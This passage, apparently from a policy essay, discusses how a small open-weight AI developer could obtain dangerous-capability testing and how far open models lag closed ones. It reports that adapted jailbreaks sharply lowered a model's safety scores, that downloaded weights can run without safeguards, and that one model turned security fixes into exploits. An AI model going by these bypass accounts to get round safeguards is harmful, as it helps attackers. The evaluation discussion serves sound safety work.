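The company could take the first step this week, because CAISI's set of 285 hacking challenges and ExploitBench are both public. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives an idea of the price. One long run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute did ten runs per model, which would cost between $12 and $850 per model at those prices.

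A model may have seen the answers to public tests in training, which would make it look more capable than it is. A company worried about danger can tolerate this error because it overstates the risk. The error would be a worse problem if the company wanted to prove to a customer that its safeguards worked.

DeepSeek took the second step in 2026, when it paid Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to test an updated V4 Pro for hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. The two agreed on the payment in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might make laboratory troubleshooting easier for people without the relevant knowledge. Jailbreaks adapted to the model cut its safety scores by roughly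 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

If the number in the model's name is its release date, 13 August, the report appeared 15 weeks after the release. An evaluator can work much faster. SecureBio (2026) had unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 for one week. Neither evaluator published its fee. Our company would probably order a smaller evaluation than DeepSeek did.

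At the third step, the company depends on someone else's choice. It can write to CAISI, though the centre has no procedure for such requests. It can also write to AISI, which said it picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released. A fifth-ranked model would not meet that description. By contrast, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. Open registration tells companies where to apply, but it does not mean that the tests cover weapons in depth.

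The company has to stop at the fourth step, because a sponsor needs a classified contract to justify a facility clearance, and wanting a safety test does not qualify. Without that clearance, the company cannot get its staff cleared, so it cannot take part in classified testing of its own model. The government generally pays for the background investigations, so money is not the obstacle, although the company would need someone to run its security.

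Even if the company found a sponsor, its latest model would be superseded before the clearances came through. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, Z.ai released GLM-4.6 on 30 September 2025, three successors by early April 2026, and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, or a new version about every 65 days. If the clearances took only six months, a developer working at that pace would have released nearly three more versions before the classified tests began.

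This company could avoid the last three steps because it publishes its weights. An NNSA laboratory could download the model, put it on a classified machine and have its own cleared physicists test it. No employee of the company would need a clearance, and unlike Anthropic, the company would not need a cloud provider with approved computers. The laboratory might not be able to tell the company what it found, but it could send a warning at a lower classification level, as NNSA did with its list of indicators. The agency would only have to decide to spend specialists' time on the model. NNSA may already do this with the strongest open models, and it would have good reason not to disclose it.

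### How far behind the open models are

Whether the agency should spend its time that way depends on how soon open-weight models reach the abilities that worry testers in closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, and the British and American institutes have made their own:

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
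| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The sources disagree on whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the open models had caught up somewhat. Epoch's overall estimate grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

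Part of the spread arises because closed models improve in jumps. On Epoch's index of overall ability, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April. If the danger threshold had been 150, Kimi would have reached it eight months after GPT-5. If it had been 151, and Gemini 3 Pro had been the first closed model to reach it, the lag would have been five months. The margins of error on these scores overlap, so the example shows only how much the lag can change when the threshold moves by one point.

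### What early testing buys

If open-weight models lag closed models by m months, an open-weight model that nobody has tested will cross a danger threshold about m months after a tested closed model does. From then on, anyone who wants the dangerous ability can download the model and strip out its safeguards.

In hacking, month 0 was arguably April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made jumps that AISI counts among the largest it has seen. With m between 4 and 8, an open-weight equivalent was due between August and December. Kimi K3 came out before that, in July, and fell well short. It never reached full control of the target software in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. In October, Epoch placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six or seven months before, so it had either just matched the April models or fallen slightly short. AISI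 warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat jumps of that size, but even the longest estimate in the table ends this month.

Testing before release lengthens the warning a little. If the review under the June executive order takes 44 days, as in the earlier example, the government and its trusted partners have that time on top of m, which gives defenders a total of about five and a half to nine and a half months. A bank or a browser maker can do a great deal in that time, but a small hospital may not be able to. The final stage of a repair is also risky. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

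A lag of four to eight months gives less protection in biology. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its strong biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent as a precaution. If that model was over the threshold, the same lag puts an open-weight equivalent between November 2025 and March 2026, so people have been able to download one for 9 to 13 months. Laboratories cannot patch a virus as developers patch software, and the fastest vaccine effort in history, against Covid-19, took about eleven months from the publication of the genome to the first authorisations. Four to eight months is too short to have a vaccine ready, though it is long enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders.

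This biological estimate should be treated with caution because AISI says its hacking results should not be used to infer the lag in other fields, and how much a model's advice helps a beginner in the laboratory is still disputed. Safeguards are easier to compare. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions, while the strictest closed model refused almost all.

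Over the two years after month 0, safeguards on closed models would be the main thing keeping the ability from attackers for only the first four to eight months, or a sixth to a third of that time. The safeguards remain useful afterwards because some attackers will never manage to run a large model themselves, but attackers with skill and money will use the open model.

Governments and companies have some control over the lag. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on abilities extracted from American ones. If so, releasing a closed model to everyone may bring month m closer, because open developers can then train on its answers. Releasing it only to trusted partners would delay that, but would favour those partners.

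Testing the largest developers first still makes sense, because dangerous abilities appear earliest in their models, and without those tests nobody would know that month 0 had come. But all of this suggests that the next test may be most useful on the strongest open-weight model. CAISI and AISI already test such models for hacking ability. No comparable tests have been published for biology or nuclear weapons, although open models are the only ones that testers can examine without anyone's permission.

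If open-weight models better than the 40-person company's are already available, its release adds almost no danger, because an attacker would use one of those. Government testers would then be sensible to turn it away, however unfair that feels to a company whose customers ask about government tests. If its model is about to become the best one that anybody can download, they should test it ahead of others, whatever the company's size and before it publishes the weights. The company currently has no official way to tell them that this is coming.

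### Proposals for wider access

Publishing selection criteria would be the cheapest remedy. The Federation of American Scientists wants this done for the trusted partners under the June order, and CAISI could publish similar criteria for testing. For instance, a rule that covered any model likely to lead the open-weight field would include the most important cases without overloading the testers. The federation also suggests that federally funded research centres check the government's cyber assessments, which it admits would add time and expense. Similar checks could work for nuclear testing if the Energy Department agreed, because Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are such centres.

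For testing that doesn't involve secrets, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, assign one to each job, and fund the system with fees from companies that opt in. If the fee rose with company size, a small developer would gain more from this than a large one, because it could no longer be suspected of choosing a friendly tester. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the largest developers in civilian hands, unlike the June order, which relies on the NSA, and would make those developers hire licensed verifiers. It would not oblige anyone to test our company's model, but it might create enough paid work for verifiers that a company of 40 people could find one with time to spare. Neither proposal would get the company an answer about bomb design, which would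 still require a government laboratory willing to test its model.
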